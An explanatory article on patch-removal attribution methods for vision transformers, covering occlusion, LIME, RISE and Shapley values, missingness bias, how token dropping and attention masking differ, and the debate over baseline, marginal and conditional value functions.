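# Out-of-distribution inputs in perturbation-based explanations of vision transformers

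## How patch-removal explanations work

A vision transformer (ViT) is a neural network that classifies an image by cutting it into square patches and processing the patches as a set of vectors. It outputs a list of class probabilities but doesn't show which parts of the image produced them. One popular family of explanation methods tries to find this out by hiding some patches, running the model again and recording how much the prediction changes. The result is an attribution, a score for each patch that measures how much it contributed to a given prediction. People usually view these scores as a heat map over the image.

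A digital image cannot have blank pixels, so a removed patch has to be filled with something, usually black or grey. A model trained on ordinary photographs has probably never processed an image like this. Researchers call such an input out-of-distribution, or off-manifold, meaning that the training data contained nothing of its kind. The scores may then describe how the model reacts to the filled patches more than how it uses the picture.

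### From pixels to a class

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer (ViT). The ViT divides an image into N = HW/P² square patches, where H and W are the height and width of the image and P is the side of a patch, all in pixels. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels with 16 × 16 patches therefore has 196 patches, in a 14 × 14 grid. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values. A learned linear map turns these values into a vector of fixed length, and the model adds a position embedding, a learned vector that marks the patch's place in the image. The sum is the patch's token.

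The model then puts one extra token in front of the 196. This class token belongs to no patch and collects information from the others. All 197 tokens pass through a stack of layers (12 in ViT-Base, the smallest version in the paper, with 86 million parameters), each with two steps. In the attention step, each token computes a weight for all 197 tokens and takes in a weighted mixture of their contents. In the other step, a small network processes each token separately. After the last layer, a linear classifier turns the class token alone into one score per class, and a final formula converts the scores to probabilities.

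Attention in a vision transformer is global from the first layer, so a black patch in a corner can affect the class token immediately. Each token also encodes its patch's position, so the model doesn't need a complete grid. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, therefore deleted the tokens of removed patches (token dropping). One can also keep the tokens and stop the others from attending to them (attention masking). A convolutional network allows neither method because it slides filters across a continuous image.

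Attention weights give an incomplete picture of what a vision transformer's output depends on, because attention is one component in a long sequence of nonlinear operations. Covert, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, therefore advise against using the weights as the explanation. Removal methods instead measure how the output changes when patches are removed.

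### Occlusion, LIME and RISE

The simplest removal method is occlusion. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) tested whether a classifier locates the object in a photograph or relies on the surroundings. They slid a grey square across the image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, that probability dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the top prediction became "tennis ball".

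The same idea applied to patches is leave-one-out, which scores patch i as f(x) − f(x without patch i), where f is the model's output for the class in question. For 196 patches this takes only 197 runs of the model, one on the full image and one with each patch removed. However, leave-one-out underrates redundant patches. If either ear of a dog alone is enough for the prediction, removing one ear changes almost nothing, so both ears score near zero.

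Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, hid regions in random combinations. Their method, LIME, works like this:

1. Segment the image into superpixels, which are contiguous regions of similar pixels.
2. Draw many random on/off patterns, grey out the superpixels that are off, and run the model on each altered image.
3. Give each altered image a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original.
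4. Fit a simple linear model that predicts the outputs from the on/off patterns. Its coefficients are the scores.

The linear model only has to hold near the original image, so step 3 gives more weight to lightly altered images. Ribeiro and colleagues also limit the number of superpixels that can receive a score, to keep the explanation readable. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) gives the LIME software's default settings as 50 superpixels and 1,000 samples. More recently, *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) applies LIME to scanned documents and studies how the segmentation step affects the result.

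RISE (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) does not use a linear model. It generates a small random grid of zeros and ones, smoothly enlarges it to the size of the image, shifts it by a random offset and multiplies the image by it, which darkens some areas. A pixel's score is the model's average output over many such masks, weighted by how visible each mask leaves the pixel. A pixel therefore counts as important if the model tends to be more confident when it is visible. Petsiuk and colleagues chose smooth masks because they were worried about how the masks themselves affect the model. Masking pixels independently can cause adversarial effects, in which slight changes in pixel values sharply change the model's confidence, and smooth masks also avoid adding sharp edges.

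### Shapley values, with a three-patch example

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a joint profit among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built their SHAP framework on it. The patches are the players. The value function v gives the model's output for each subset of patches kept, and the score of patch i is its average effect when it joins a subset S of the others:

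φ(i) = Σ ( |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ) × ( v(S with i) − v(S) )

Here d is the number of patches, |S| is the number of patches in S, and the sum runs over every subset S that leaves out i. The factorial factor gives every subset size the same total weight.

Suppose an image has just three patches, showing a dog's face, its body and some grass. The probabilities of "dog" below are invented.

| Visible patches | Output |
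|---|---|
| none | 0.10 |
| face | 0.60 |
| body | 0.50 |
| grass | 0.10 |
| face, body | 0.80 |
| face, grass | 0.70 |
| body, grass | 0.50 |
| all three | 0.90 |

With d = 3 the factor is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 for each subset of one patch and 1/3 when S holds both other patches. For the face this gives

1/3 × (0.60 − 0.10) + 1/6 × (0.80 − 0.50) + 1/6 × (0.70 − 0.10) + 1/3 × (0.90 − 0.50) = 0.45.

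The same sum gives 0.30 for the body and 0.05 for the grass. The three scores add up to 0.80, which equals the full output minus the empty output (0.90 − 0.10). Leave-one-out on the same table gives 0.40, 0.20 and 0.10. These add up to only 0.70 because the face and the body partly duplicate each other and leave-one-out never measures either of them alone.

Lundberg and Lee call the summing property local accuracy. They proved that Shapley values are the only additive scores that have this property, give zero to absent features, and never lower a feature's score when its contribution to the model rises. This is a strong argument for the averaging rule, but the proof doesn't cover how the numbers in the table are obtained.

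An image of 196 patches has 2^196 subsets, about 10^59, which is too many to evaluate, so every practical method estimates Shapley values rather than computing them exactly. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP estimates them using a regression like LIME's with different weights, and Covert, Kim and Lee found that it needs more than 100,000 samples to converge for a ViT.

LIME gives less weight to heavily altered images. The Shapley value, though more thorough, relies on them more because it must weight every subset size equally. Half the weight for any patch therefore falls on comparisons in which fewer than half of the other patches are visible.

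### Three choices behind every method

These methods share most of their parts, although they look different. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) fitted 26 explanation methods into one scheme. They argue that three choices determine a method: how it removes features, which model output it examines, and how it summarises the changes. They trace this logic to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which identifies a cause by comparing two cases that differ only in whether it is present.

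| Method | Removal | Output | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | set to zero | prediction | effect of removing one part |
| LIME (images) | default value | prediction | coefficients of a linear model |
| RISE | set to zero | prediction | average output when visible |
| SHAP | average over possible replacements | prediction | Shapley value |

The choices can be made independently. For example, one can compute Shapley values with black patches, or leave-one-out scores with blurred ones. Covert and colleagues created and compared more than 60 new methods by recombining the parts. The out-of-distribution problem comes from the removal method, regardless of the choice in the "Summary" column.

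Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods*, set a weak formal requirement for how features are removed. There must be a function that gives an output for every subset of visible features and doesn't depend on the content of the hidden ones. Covering patches with black or a fixed crossword pattern meets this requirement, because the replacement is the same whatever it covers. However, the replacement itself can still affect the output.

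Researchers have not always treated the replacement value as an important decision. Ribeiro and colleagues describe LIME as greying out a superpixel, while Lundberg and Lee describe the same method as filling it with the average of the neighbouring pixels. These produce different images, and a model may well respond to them differently.

### One photograph, two possible causes

If half the patches in a photograph are painted black, a model's confidence might fall from 95% to 30%. The black squares may cover the evidence for its prediction, which is the effect the method is meant to measure. Or enough evidence may remain, and the model may be responding to a checkered pattern unlike anything in its training set. The drop in confidence alone doesn't show which explanation is correct.

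Jain and colleagues give a good example of the second cause. When they masked parts of a picture of a flatworm, ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, classified it as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which parts they masked. A crossword is an understandable answer for a picture covered in black squares, but it has nothing to do with the worm. Petsiuk and colleagues described the same risk for tests that build up an image piece by piece on a plain background. If the visible region happens to be oval, the classifier may call it a balloon. In both cases, the removal adds new evidence to the image.

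Jain and colleagues used the term missingness bias for a systematic distortion of predictions caused by how patches are removed rather than by the loss of their content. Because the distortion is a steady drift towards particular classes, averaging over many masks doesn't cancel it as it would random noise. Painted patches can cause it in vision transformers too. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) show a ViT that correctly classifies a brain scan as "tumor" but switches to "healthy" when black patches cover irrelevant areas and leave the tumour visible. The drift towards "healthy" persisted when they avoided masking the central patches, where a tumour was most likely to be.

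One can measure the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class on clean images and on masked ones. Sridhar and colleagues, following Jain and colleagues, use the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of class frequencies, which is zero when they match and grows as they move apart. Because it compares only overall frequencies, it misses changes that cancel out. If masking changed ten predictions from "tumor" to "healthy" and ten others from "healthy" to "tumor", the frequencies would stay the same and the divergence would be zero.

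The dog example shows how the bias can distort an attribution. Suppose that whenever two of the three patches are black, the model responds to that pattern and the probability of "dog" falls to 0.10, whichever patch is still visible. Only two entries in the table change, with the face alone dropping from 0.60 to 0.10 and the body alone from 0.50 to 0.10. The Shapley values become 0.35 for the face, 0.25 for the body and 0.20 for the grass. The grass was almost irrelevant before and is now a substantial contributor, although the model's treatment of grass in whole photographs hasn't changed. The scores still sum to 0.80, so they pass the usual arithmetic check. Leave-one-out scores don't change, because that method never blacks out more than one patch.

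In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) object to the two-cause description, which they credit to earlier work by Hooker and colleagues. They define an out-of-distribution input as one not drawn from the training distribution. They argue that, for a given trained model, replacing the features is unambiguously what changed the prediction. In their view, asking what would have happened if the altered image had been familiar means asking about a different model, trained on different data.

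Their own complaint is that readers expect an attribution to reflect what the model learned from data, but on inputs that training never covered, the output depends heavily on things like the random starting weights. They give the example of a language model trained to judge the sentiment of single words and then explained by replacing each word with a placeholder. The placeholder never occurred in training, so the model had no data from which to learn a response to it, yet every score uses that response.

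I think this objection is right about causation and leaves the practical worry where it was.

 Someone who reads the grass score as a fact about how the model handles photographs is mistaken under either description.

### Faithful maps and plausible maps

Such a reader wants faithfulness, the degree to which an attribution reflects what the model relies on. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate this from plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people. An explanation can have either without the other. They think explanations that are plausible but unfaithful are the dangerous case, and give the example of a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending with an explanation and takes it for the model's real reasoning.

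Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. It learned to detect snow. When it called a husky a wolf, the LIME map highlighted the snowy background. A map that highlighted the animal would have looked sensible but misrepresented what the classifier relied on. Before seeing any explanations, 10 of 27 graduate students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. So removal-based maps can expose a real fault, at least when the fault is this blatant.

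A map therefore shouldn't be trusted just because it looks right. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a classifier that uses the road to recognise a car. A test that compares the map with a human-drawn box around the car would penalise the map for correctly highlighting the road. Jacovi and Goldberg go further and argue that human judgement should be kept out of faithfulness tests altogether, since people who already knew how the model worked wouldn't need the explanation. They also argue that researchers should treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation simpler than the model loses something.

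Only indirect tests remain, and the field has not settled on one. A thesis on language models, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, with conclusions that vary across tasks and models. For images, a common choice is the deletion test, which removes patches in order of their scores and records how fast the prediction falls. But this test also needs a way to remove patches, and black squares can lower the prediction here for the same wrong reasons.

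## What each removal method does inside a vision transformer

Painting a patch black alters the image before the network processes it. A vision transformer also allows removal later, once the patch is a token or while the tokens exchange information. The point of removal determines how much of the patch can still affect the prediction.

Suppose we want to remove patch 40 of a 224 × 224 photograph, a piece of sky in the third row of the 14 × 14 grid. Normally, the software rescales the patch's colour values, the model turns them into a token, and every layer mixes some of that token's content into the other tokens. Six removal methods interrupt this process at different points.

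| Method | Where it acts | What the other tokens still get from patch 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Painted pixels | before the linear map | the paint colour and the position |
| Zeroed embedding | after the linear map | a constant vector, with or without the position |
| Learned mask token | after the linear map | a trained stand-in vector, usually with the position |
| Token dropping | before the first layer | nothing |
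| Attention masking before the softmax | in every attention step | nothing |
| Zeroing attention after the softmax | in every attention step | no content, but a weaker attention output |

### Painted pixels and the two meanings of "zero"

The rescaling step, called normalisation, subtracts a mean from each colour channel and divides by a standard deviation. Most image classifiers take these values from ImageNet, a collection of over 1.2 million labelled photographs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the red channel has a mean of 0.485 and a standard deviation of 0.229, so a black pixel's red value becomes (0 − 0.485)/0.229 = −2.12. Its green and blue values become −2.04 and −1.80.

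A value of zero after normalisation is therefore the dataset's mean colour, a brownish grey. Setting a patch to zero before normalisation makes it black, while doing so afterwards makes it grey. In papers, "zero" may mean either. For example, Covert and colleagues list "setting input patches to zero" among their comparison methods, which fits both readings. Jain and colleagues avoid the confusion by testing black and the mean colour under separate names. Some published ViTs use 0.5 for both constants, which puts black at −1 and makes zero a mid-grey.

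A painted patch still produces a non-empty token. The linear map multiplies the patch's 768 colour values by learned weights and adds a learned constant, the bias. If all 768 values are zero, the bias remains, and the model adds the position embedding to it. Black paint gives non-zero values, so the token also includes their weighted sums. Patches painted the same colour therefore have the same content vector and differ only in position.

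Painting over a patch also fails to remove its content when the paint matches the picture. If patch 40 shows a night sky, painting it black changes almost nothing, and black paint leaves a black line drawing on white paper nearly intact. The model has no separate signal for "removed", so it processes the painted patch as it would a real black object.

Painting over the sky removes its content but leaves a token in its position. In the first attention step, that token takes in content from the visible patches, as every token does, and the class token can later pick up that content from it.

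### Zeroed embeddings and mask tokens

Another method is to run the linear map and then replace its output with zeros. If this happens before the model adds the position embedding, the token carries only its position. If it happens afterwards, the whole vector is zero, so the position is removed too.

Even an all-zero token takes part in attention. The softmax computes attention weights by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. A score of 0 therefore contributes e⁰ = 1 to the sum, and the token gets an ordinary amount of weight. In practice the score usually isn't 0, because a ViT normalises each token before the attention step and adds a learned offset. Zeroing a hundred patches leaves a hundred identical tokens in the attention calculation. These tokens stay identical in every layer because they have the same content and no positions.

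A learned mask token is a vector that a model has been trained to treat as a stand-in for missing input. The idea comes from language models such as BERT, which learn to predict words that have been replaced with a special token. Covert and colleagues mention it as an alternative for images and point out that fine-tuning a model with zeroed patches is equivalent, since the zeroed patch then acts as a fixed mask token. A classifier trained only on whole photographs has not learned how to respond to such a vector, so inserting one has the same problem as painting over the patch.

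Some pretrained models are trained with masked patches. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis et al., 2026) notes that DINOv2, a ViT that learns from images without labels, is trained partly to predict the content of masked patches. A classifier built on DINOv2 may still handle hidden patches poorly, because whoever adds the classifier may train it only on whole images.

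### Dropping the token

Jain and colleagues delete tokens after the model adds position embeddings, so the remaining tokens keep their original positions. If they deleted patch 40 before this step, patch 41 would take its position and every later patch would also shift.

Nothing from patch 40 enters the attention layers now, neither colour nor position. However, the gap can be informative, because the tokens for positions 39 and 41 are present and the one for 40 isn't. If someone removes exactly the patches that show a bird, the remaining positions outline a bird. When Covert and colleagues retrained classifiers on images without their most important patches, several rival explanation methods outperformed theirs. They suspected that the shape and position of the deleted area were revealing the class. When they retrained without position embeddings, their method performed best when few patches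 were deleted. An ordinary classifier is less likely to use gaps this way, since its training images had none. Attention masking leaves the same gap, as does any method that makes removed patches recognisable.

Dropping is also coarse. A token is either there or not, so one cannot remove a third of it. Where a region cuts through a patch, Jain and colleagues drop every token that the region touches. They describe the extra loss as slight, which is fair for large regions but not for small ones:

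- A 56 × 56 square from a regular grid touches 4 × 4 tokens of 16 × 16 pixels. The model loses 4,096 pixels instead of 3,136, or 31% more.
- A 14 × 14 square that straddles a corner between tokens touches four of them. The model loses 1,024 pixels instead of 196, more than five times as much.

The same rule affects LIME when it uses superpixels, whose irregular borders cut through many patches. If two neighbouring superpixels share a token, switching off either one removes the whole token, so each region's score partly reflects its neighbour's content. Painting over pixels avoids this problem because the painted area can follow any outline.

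Token dropping can't be used with masks that have intermediate values, because each token is either kept or dropped. Jain and colleagues tested an explanation method that learns a weight between 0 and 1 for each patch, and could apply it only to a convolutional network with blacked-out pixels. The smooth masks of RISE, which darken an image by degrees, would need a cutoff to work with token dropping.

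### Masking attention before the softmax

Graphics processors process images in batches and work best when every image has the same number of tokens. Covert and colleagues therefore keep all the tokens and block attention to the removed ones. When images in a batch have different numbers of patches left, Jain and colleagues pad the shorter sequences with dummy tokens and mask those.

In the attention step, learned linear maps give each token three vectors, a query, a key and a value. The score between two tokens is the product of one token's query and the other's key, and the resulting weights determine how much of each value a token takes in. With masking, Covert and colleagues compute the weights A and the output as

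A = softmax( (QKᵀ − (1 − S)·∞) / √h′ )

output = AV

Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values, one row per token, and h′ is the length of a query. Every row of the matrix S is the same list, with a 1 for each visible token and a 0 for each removed one. The class token always counts as visible. The subtracted term is zero for visible tokens, but it lowers a removed token's score to minus infinity, whose exponential is zero. Software uses a very large negative number instead of minus infinity.

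If three tokens have attention weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, removing the second drops its exponential from the softmax sum. The softmax then divides the other two weights by 0.7, which gives 0.71, 0 and 0.29, the same result as if the second token had never existed. The weights still add up to 1, and the ratio between the two visible tokens is still 5 to 2.

The mask stops other tokens from attending to token 40, but token 40 still has a query, takes in content from the visible tokens and carries its piece of sky from layer to layer. If the mask were applied only in the first layer, information about the sky could reach the other tokens in the second, so Covert and colleagues apply it in every layer.

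### When masking equals dropping

For the standard ViT, masking and dropping give exactly the same prediction. The visible tokens enter the first layer with the same vectors under both methods, so their queries, keys and values are the same. Removed tokens get zero attention weight under masking and don't exist under dropping, so the attention outputs for the visible tokens also match. The rest of the layer processes each token separately, so the visible tokens leave the layer with the same vectors. The same argument applies to every later layer, so the class token that the classifier uses is the same under both methods.

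The argument holds only if attention is the only step that mixes tokens and the final prediction doesn't use the removed ones. Some models fail the second condition because they have no class token and instead average all the patch tokens at the end. If half of the 196 patches are hidden, half of that average comes from tokens that have carried the hidden content through the whole network. Dropping those tokens removes them from the average, but masking attention alone doesn't. Covert and colleagues' remedy is to average only the tokens that weren't removed.

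Patches are harder to remove fully from hierarchical transformers, such as Swin v2 and PVT v2 in the study by Baxevanakis and colleagues. Both models average the final patch tokens, but the way they compute attention and merge tokens causes bigger problems. Swin v2 computes attention within small windows that shift from layer to layer. This requires a complete grid, and dropping tokens leaves holes in it. If every patch in a window is hidden, the softmax has nothing to weight. Swin also merges neighbouring tokens between stages, so a hidden patch's content can reach a visible neighbour outside the attention step. PVT v2 also blends neighbours, because it condenses the grid of keys and values before computing attention. A paper that reports "attention masking" for these models has to explain what happened at the merging steps, or readers can't tell whether the patches' content was removed.

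### Zeroing attention after the softmax

Setting the unwanted attention weights to zero after the softmax seems simpler. In the three-token example this gives 0.5, 0 and 0.2, which add up to 0.7. If the values of the three tokens were 4, 1 and 2, the full attention output would be 2.7. Masking before the softmax would give 3.43, and zeroing afterwards would give 2.4, which is 30% less than the masked output.

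The loss grows with the share of attention that the removed patches held. If they held 90%, the output would shrink to a tenth of what masking before the softmax gives. Each layer adds the attention output to the token's existing vector, so a smaller output adds less information from the rest of the image. Covert and colleagues, who include this variant in their comparison, note that ViTs often apply dropout at the same point. Dropout, a training technique that switches off random connections, normally scales up the remaining ones to compensate, while plain zeroing doesn't.

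A less obvious fault is that the output still depends on what the hidden patch contained, even though its value never enters the sum. Suppose the second patch had been duller and had received a weight of 0.1 instead of 0.3. The visible tokens would then have had weights of 0.64 and 0.26, and zeroing the second weight would not change them. This dependence violates Covert, Lundberg and Lee's formal requirement that the result of any removal method not depend on hidden content. Masking before the softmax gives 0.71 and 0.29 in both cases.

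### Why a shorter set of tokens is still unfamiliar

Unlike painting over patches, dropping or properly masking them adds no false content, but it still produces an input that training never included. An ordinary ViT is trained only on full sets of 196 patch tokens and a class token. If a token spread its attention evenly, each of the 197 would get about 0.5% of it. With only 49 patches and the class token left, each would get 2%. Real attention is uneven, but the remaining tokens still share all of it, so later layers receive combinations that whole photographs may never produce.

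Covert and colleagues treat masked images as off-manifold and recommend training or fine-tuning the model with random masks. Jain and colleagues hold that dropping tokens largely avoids the bias without retraining. Examining how the removal methods work can't settle this disagreement, because it shows that the input is new but not how badly a given model handles it.

Training also affects which inputs are out of distribution for a model. Jain and colleagues trained their main models with only random crops and horizontal flips, so the training images contained no missing patches or pasted squares. Baxevanakis and colleagues list CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one photograph into another, among the training techniques of DeiT3, a widely used family of ViTs. DeiT3's training images therefore included hard-edged blocks, though possibly not solid black ones.

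### Tokens as working memory

Removing a patch takes away a piece of the picture, and it can also take away a token where the network stores intermediate results. The patch of sky may be useful for such storage because there is so little in it.

*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) reports that about 2% of the tokens in the largest DINOv2 model have vectors roughly ten times as long as the rest. These high-norm tokens appear around the 15th of 40 layers, mostly in background areas where a patch closely resembles its neighbours. Simple linear models recovered a patch's position from 41.7% of ordinary tokens, but from only 22.8% of high-norm tokens. High-norm tokens held more information about the whole image. A classifier given a single token identified car models with 85.2% accuracy from a high-norm token and 10.8% from an ordinary one. The gap on ImageNet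 was much smaller, at 69.0% against 65.8%.

Darcet and colleagues concluded that the network reuses uninformative patches to store and process global information. When they trained models with registers, a few extra tokens that don't correspond to any patch, the high-norm patches disappeared.

If this is right, dropping a patch of sky can also remove a token the model uses for storage. The prediction might then change even though nothing in that part of the picture mattered, and the attribution would highlight empty background. Painting the patch black removes the sky but leaves the token available for computation. That is better for most people who look at a heat map, because they want to know which parts of the picture mattered, though one can object that the patch isn't fully gone.

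It is less clear how much the network depends on these high-norm tokens. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) traces them to a handful of neurons. Silencing ten of these neurons in OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, a model trained on pairs of images and captions, cut its ImageNet accuracy from 71.3% to 55.6%. Adding one extra key and value to each attention step restored the full 71.3%. These were averaged over 1,000 images and kept the same for every input, so they couldn't store anything about a particular image. For this task at least, the network seems to need something constant to attend to more than it needs a place to store information about the image, even though the tokens do contain such information.

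Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, report that high-norm patches hardly matter. They split the activations in one layer of DINOv2-small into separate features and switched off the five most active. This changed the model's representation of the image by only 0.31% for high-norm patches, compared with 48.17% for the registers of a sister model. The result is weak evidence against the memory view. Darcet and colleagues found high-norm tokens only in the three largest of six DINOv2 sizes, which don't include small. Varma and colleagues counted the longest 2.37% of vectors as high-norm, but in a small model these may be ordinary tokens. However, Baxevanakis and colleagues found high-norm tokens in small versions of other models, including DeiT3-S, so size isn't a reliable guide in general.

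Patch removal also differs from these experiments. Silencing neurons prevents high-norm tokens from forming anywhere, whereas patch 40 is dropped before the first layer, long before such tokens appear, so the network may well use another piece of sky instead. Dropping a single patch would then do no harm. The risk is greater when most of the background is gone, as in many of the subsets that Shapley values require.

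Jiang and colleagues' method can add a register to a trained model without retraining and move the high-norm activity into it, while OpenCLIP's accuracy stays at 71.3%. One could check this by computing the same attribution with and without the register. If the scores of empty background patches fell when the register was present, they had been measuring the loss of information the model stored there rather than the loss of the patches' visual content.

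## Theory: what the model should be asked about a partial image

A trained classifier's output is defined for a whole photograph but not for part of one. Every removal method still produces an output, and whether that output is right depends on what someone wants to learn from the attribution. Theorists treat this as a choice of value function. Most of their examples use tabular data on loan applicants or patients, but the arguments also apply to image patches.

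### Three value functions

Let x be the image, S the set of kept patches and f the model's output. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gives formulas for three value functions that differ only in what replaces the other patches. E denotes an average over images X drawn from the training distribution.

| Value function | Formula | What fills the gaps |
|---|---|---|
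| Baseline | v(S) = f(x on S, b elsewhere) | fixed content b, such as black |
| Marginal | v(S) = E[ f(x on S, X elsewhere) ] | patches from random images |
| Conditional | v(S) = E[ f(X), given that X matches x on S ] | patches from images that match the kept ones |

Suppose the removed patch shows a dog's face. The baseline function replaces it with a black square. The marginal function fills the gap with the same patch from random photographs, so a car tyre or a piece of sky may appear where the face was. The conditional function uses only photographs that match the visible body, so it fills the gap with plausible dog faces. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) similarly shows that marginal replacement in census data can produce a record of someone who is both "never married" and a "husband".

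Researchers call the marginal function off-manifold or interventional, and the conditional one on-manifold or observational. The baseline function is off-manifold too. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional function but used the marginal one in their experiments because it is much easier to compute.

Token dropping matches none of the three formulas, because it removes patches without replacing them. The output of an ordinary ViT on a shorter set of tokens has no agreed meaning. A surrogate, a copy of the model fine-tuned on images with missing patches, can learn to approximate the conditional value.

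### Two models that agree on every real image

A small example shows how much the choice matters. An image has two patches, A and B, each bright (1) or dark (0). Half the images in the data are (1,1) and half are (0,0), so the patches always match. Model 1 uses only patch A and outputs its value. Model 2 does the same with B. The two models therefore agree on every real image.

For the image (1,1), with dark patches as the baseline, model 1 has these values:

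| Patches kept | Baseline | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The row for B explains most of the dispute. Replacing A with a dark patch makes model 1 output 0. Replacing it with a random patch, which is bright half the time, gives an average output of 0.5. But in real images, A is always bright when B is, so the conditional value is 1.

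With two patches, the Shapley value is the plain average of two effects, adding the patch to nothing and adding it to the other patch. For B in the conditional column these are 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and 1 − 1 = 0, which average 0.25. The full results for (A, B) are:

| | Baseline | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0) | (0.25, 0.25) |
| Model 2 | (0, 1) | (0, 0.5) | (0.25, 0.25) |

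Baseline and marginal scores identify the patch that each model uses, but only because they include the models' outputs on (1,0) and (0,1), which never occur in the data. Conditional scores use only real images, so they are identical across the models and give half the credit to a patch that the model doesn't use.

Off-data images can also mislead. A third model, which outputs 4A − 3B, agrees with the other two on every real image because A and B are always equal there. Its baseline scores are (4, −3), its marginal scores are (2, −1.5), and its conditional scores are again (0.25, 0.25). A reader who saw −3 for patch B would conclude that a bright B counts strongly against the class, although no real image would show that effect. The training labels couldn't have ruled out the coefficients 4 and −3 either, because only their sum, 1, affects the output when A and B are equal.

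Patches in real photographs rarely match perfectly. If A and B disagreed in one image out of ten, the conditional scores for model 1 would be 0.30 and 0.20, so the unused patch would still get two fifths of the credit.

### The argument for conditional values

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, think an explanation should treat such models alike. They point out that correlated data satisfy constraints, such as A − B = 0 in the example. Adding a multiple of a constraint to a model doesn't change its output on real data. For instance, adding 3(A − B) to model 1 gives 4A − 3B. Such a change alters marginal scores but not conditional scores.

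Frye and colleagues tested this on records of 49,000 people from the 1994 US census. They trained a network to predict from 13 features whether someone earned more than $50,000, then fine-tuned it with a penalty for changing its output when they switched the entry for sex. The fine-tuned network made the same prediction as the original for 98.5% of the data, with the same test accuracy. The marginal score for sex fell to zero, while the conditional scores for the two networks were similar. They conclude that marginal scores can hide a bias.

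The zero is defensible, though, because the fine-tuned network had stopped using the sex entry and presumably inferred sex from other entries. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes a clearer failure, an attack in which Slack and colleagues (2020) built models that relied solely on a sensitive feature, such as race, for every realistic input and behaved differently only on unrealistic ones. The off-manifold Shapley values gave the sensitive feature no credit, which is wrong by any standard because that feature decided every real prediction.

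In another experiment, Frye and colleagues built a problem with a known answer. Each data point had 20 features that normally agreed, apart from some noise. In 1% of the points, the outliers, the first five features took the opposite value. A detector found the outliers with 100% accuracy, so a correct explanation had to give those five features the highest scores. Marginal scores failed this test for a quarter of the outliers at the lowest noise level and two thirds at the highest, and conditional scores failed far less often. The marginal method failed because it mixes features from different data points, which creates disagreements and so produces new outliers. A detector of unusual feature combinations is close to the worst case for this kind of replacement, and an image classifier may be less sensitive to it.

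Covert and colleagues argue in *Explaining by Removing* that the conditional function is the only one consistent with the standard axioms of probability. This is a good reason to use it if v(S) is supposed to be the best estimate of the model's output that someone could make from the patches in S alone. It is less clear that a person studying a heat map wants such an estimate.

Frye and colleagues prove that for a perfectly accurate model, the conditional value becomes the true probability of the label given the kept features. They then trained a model to use ten yes/no answers about drug use to predict whether people had taken LSD. Its conditional scores agreed with scores they obtained by training a separate model on each of the 1,024 subsets of answers and measuring its accuracy. So for a good model, conditional scores mostly describe which features predict the label, and one could learn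 that without examining the model.

### The causal reply

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend the marginal function by distinguishing the features of a real object from the numbers entered into a program. In the world, a bright A comes with a bright B, but someone running the program can set B to any value without changing A. An explanation of the program concerns how it responds to such inputs, regardless of what causes A and B to be correlated in the world.

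They express this with the do-operator from Judea Pearl's theory of causality, in which do(B = 1) means setting B to 1 rather than observing that it is 1. Setting an input gives no information about the others, so they keep their usual distribution, and the average output is the marginal value. Conditioning on B = 1 instead changes the distribution of A, so A's effect appears in B's score. Their main example, Model 1, proves that a feature can have a non-zero conditional score even when the model doesn't depend on it.

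This seems to contradict the guarantee that Shapley values give a score of zero to any player that contributes nothing. Janzing and colleagues point out that the guarantee applies to v, not to f. In the conditional column above, adding B to the empty set raises v from 0.5 to 1, so B contributes to v even though model 1 doesn't use it. The Shapley axioms therefore don't determine which value function to use.

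Sundararajan and Najmi make a similar complaint. They consider the Shapley value's uniqueness meaningless for explanation because it holds only once v is fixed, and researchers use many versions of v that produce very different scores. They trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients, and it used only three of the ten features, but conditional scores also gave credit to the other seven. They worry that in a fairness check, an attribution could suggest that a model uses a forbidden feature when it doesn't. They prefer a method that uses a fixed baseline.

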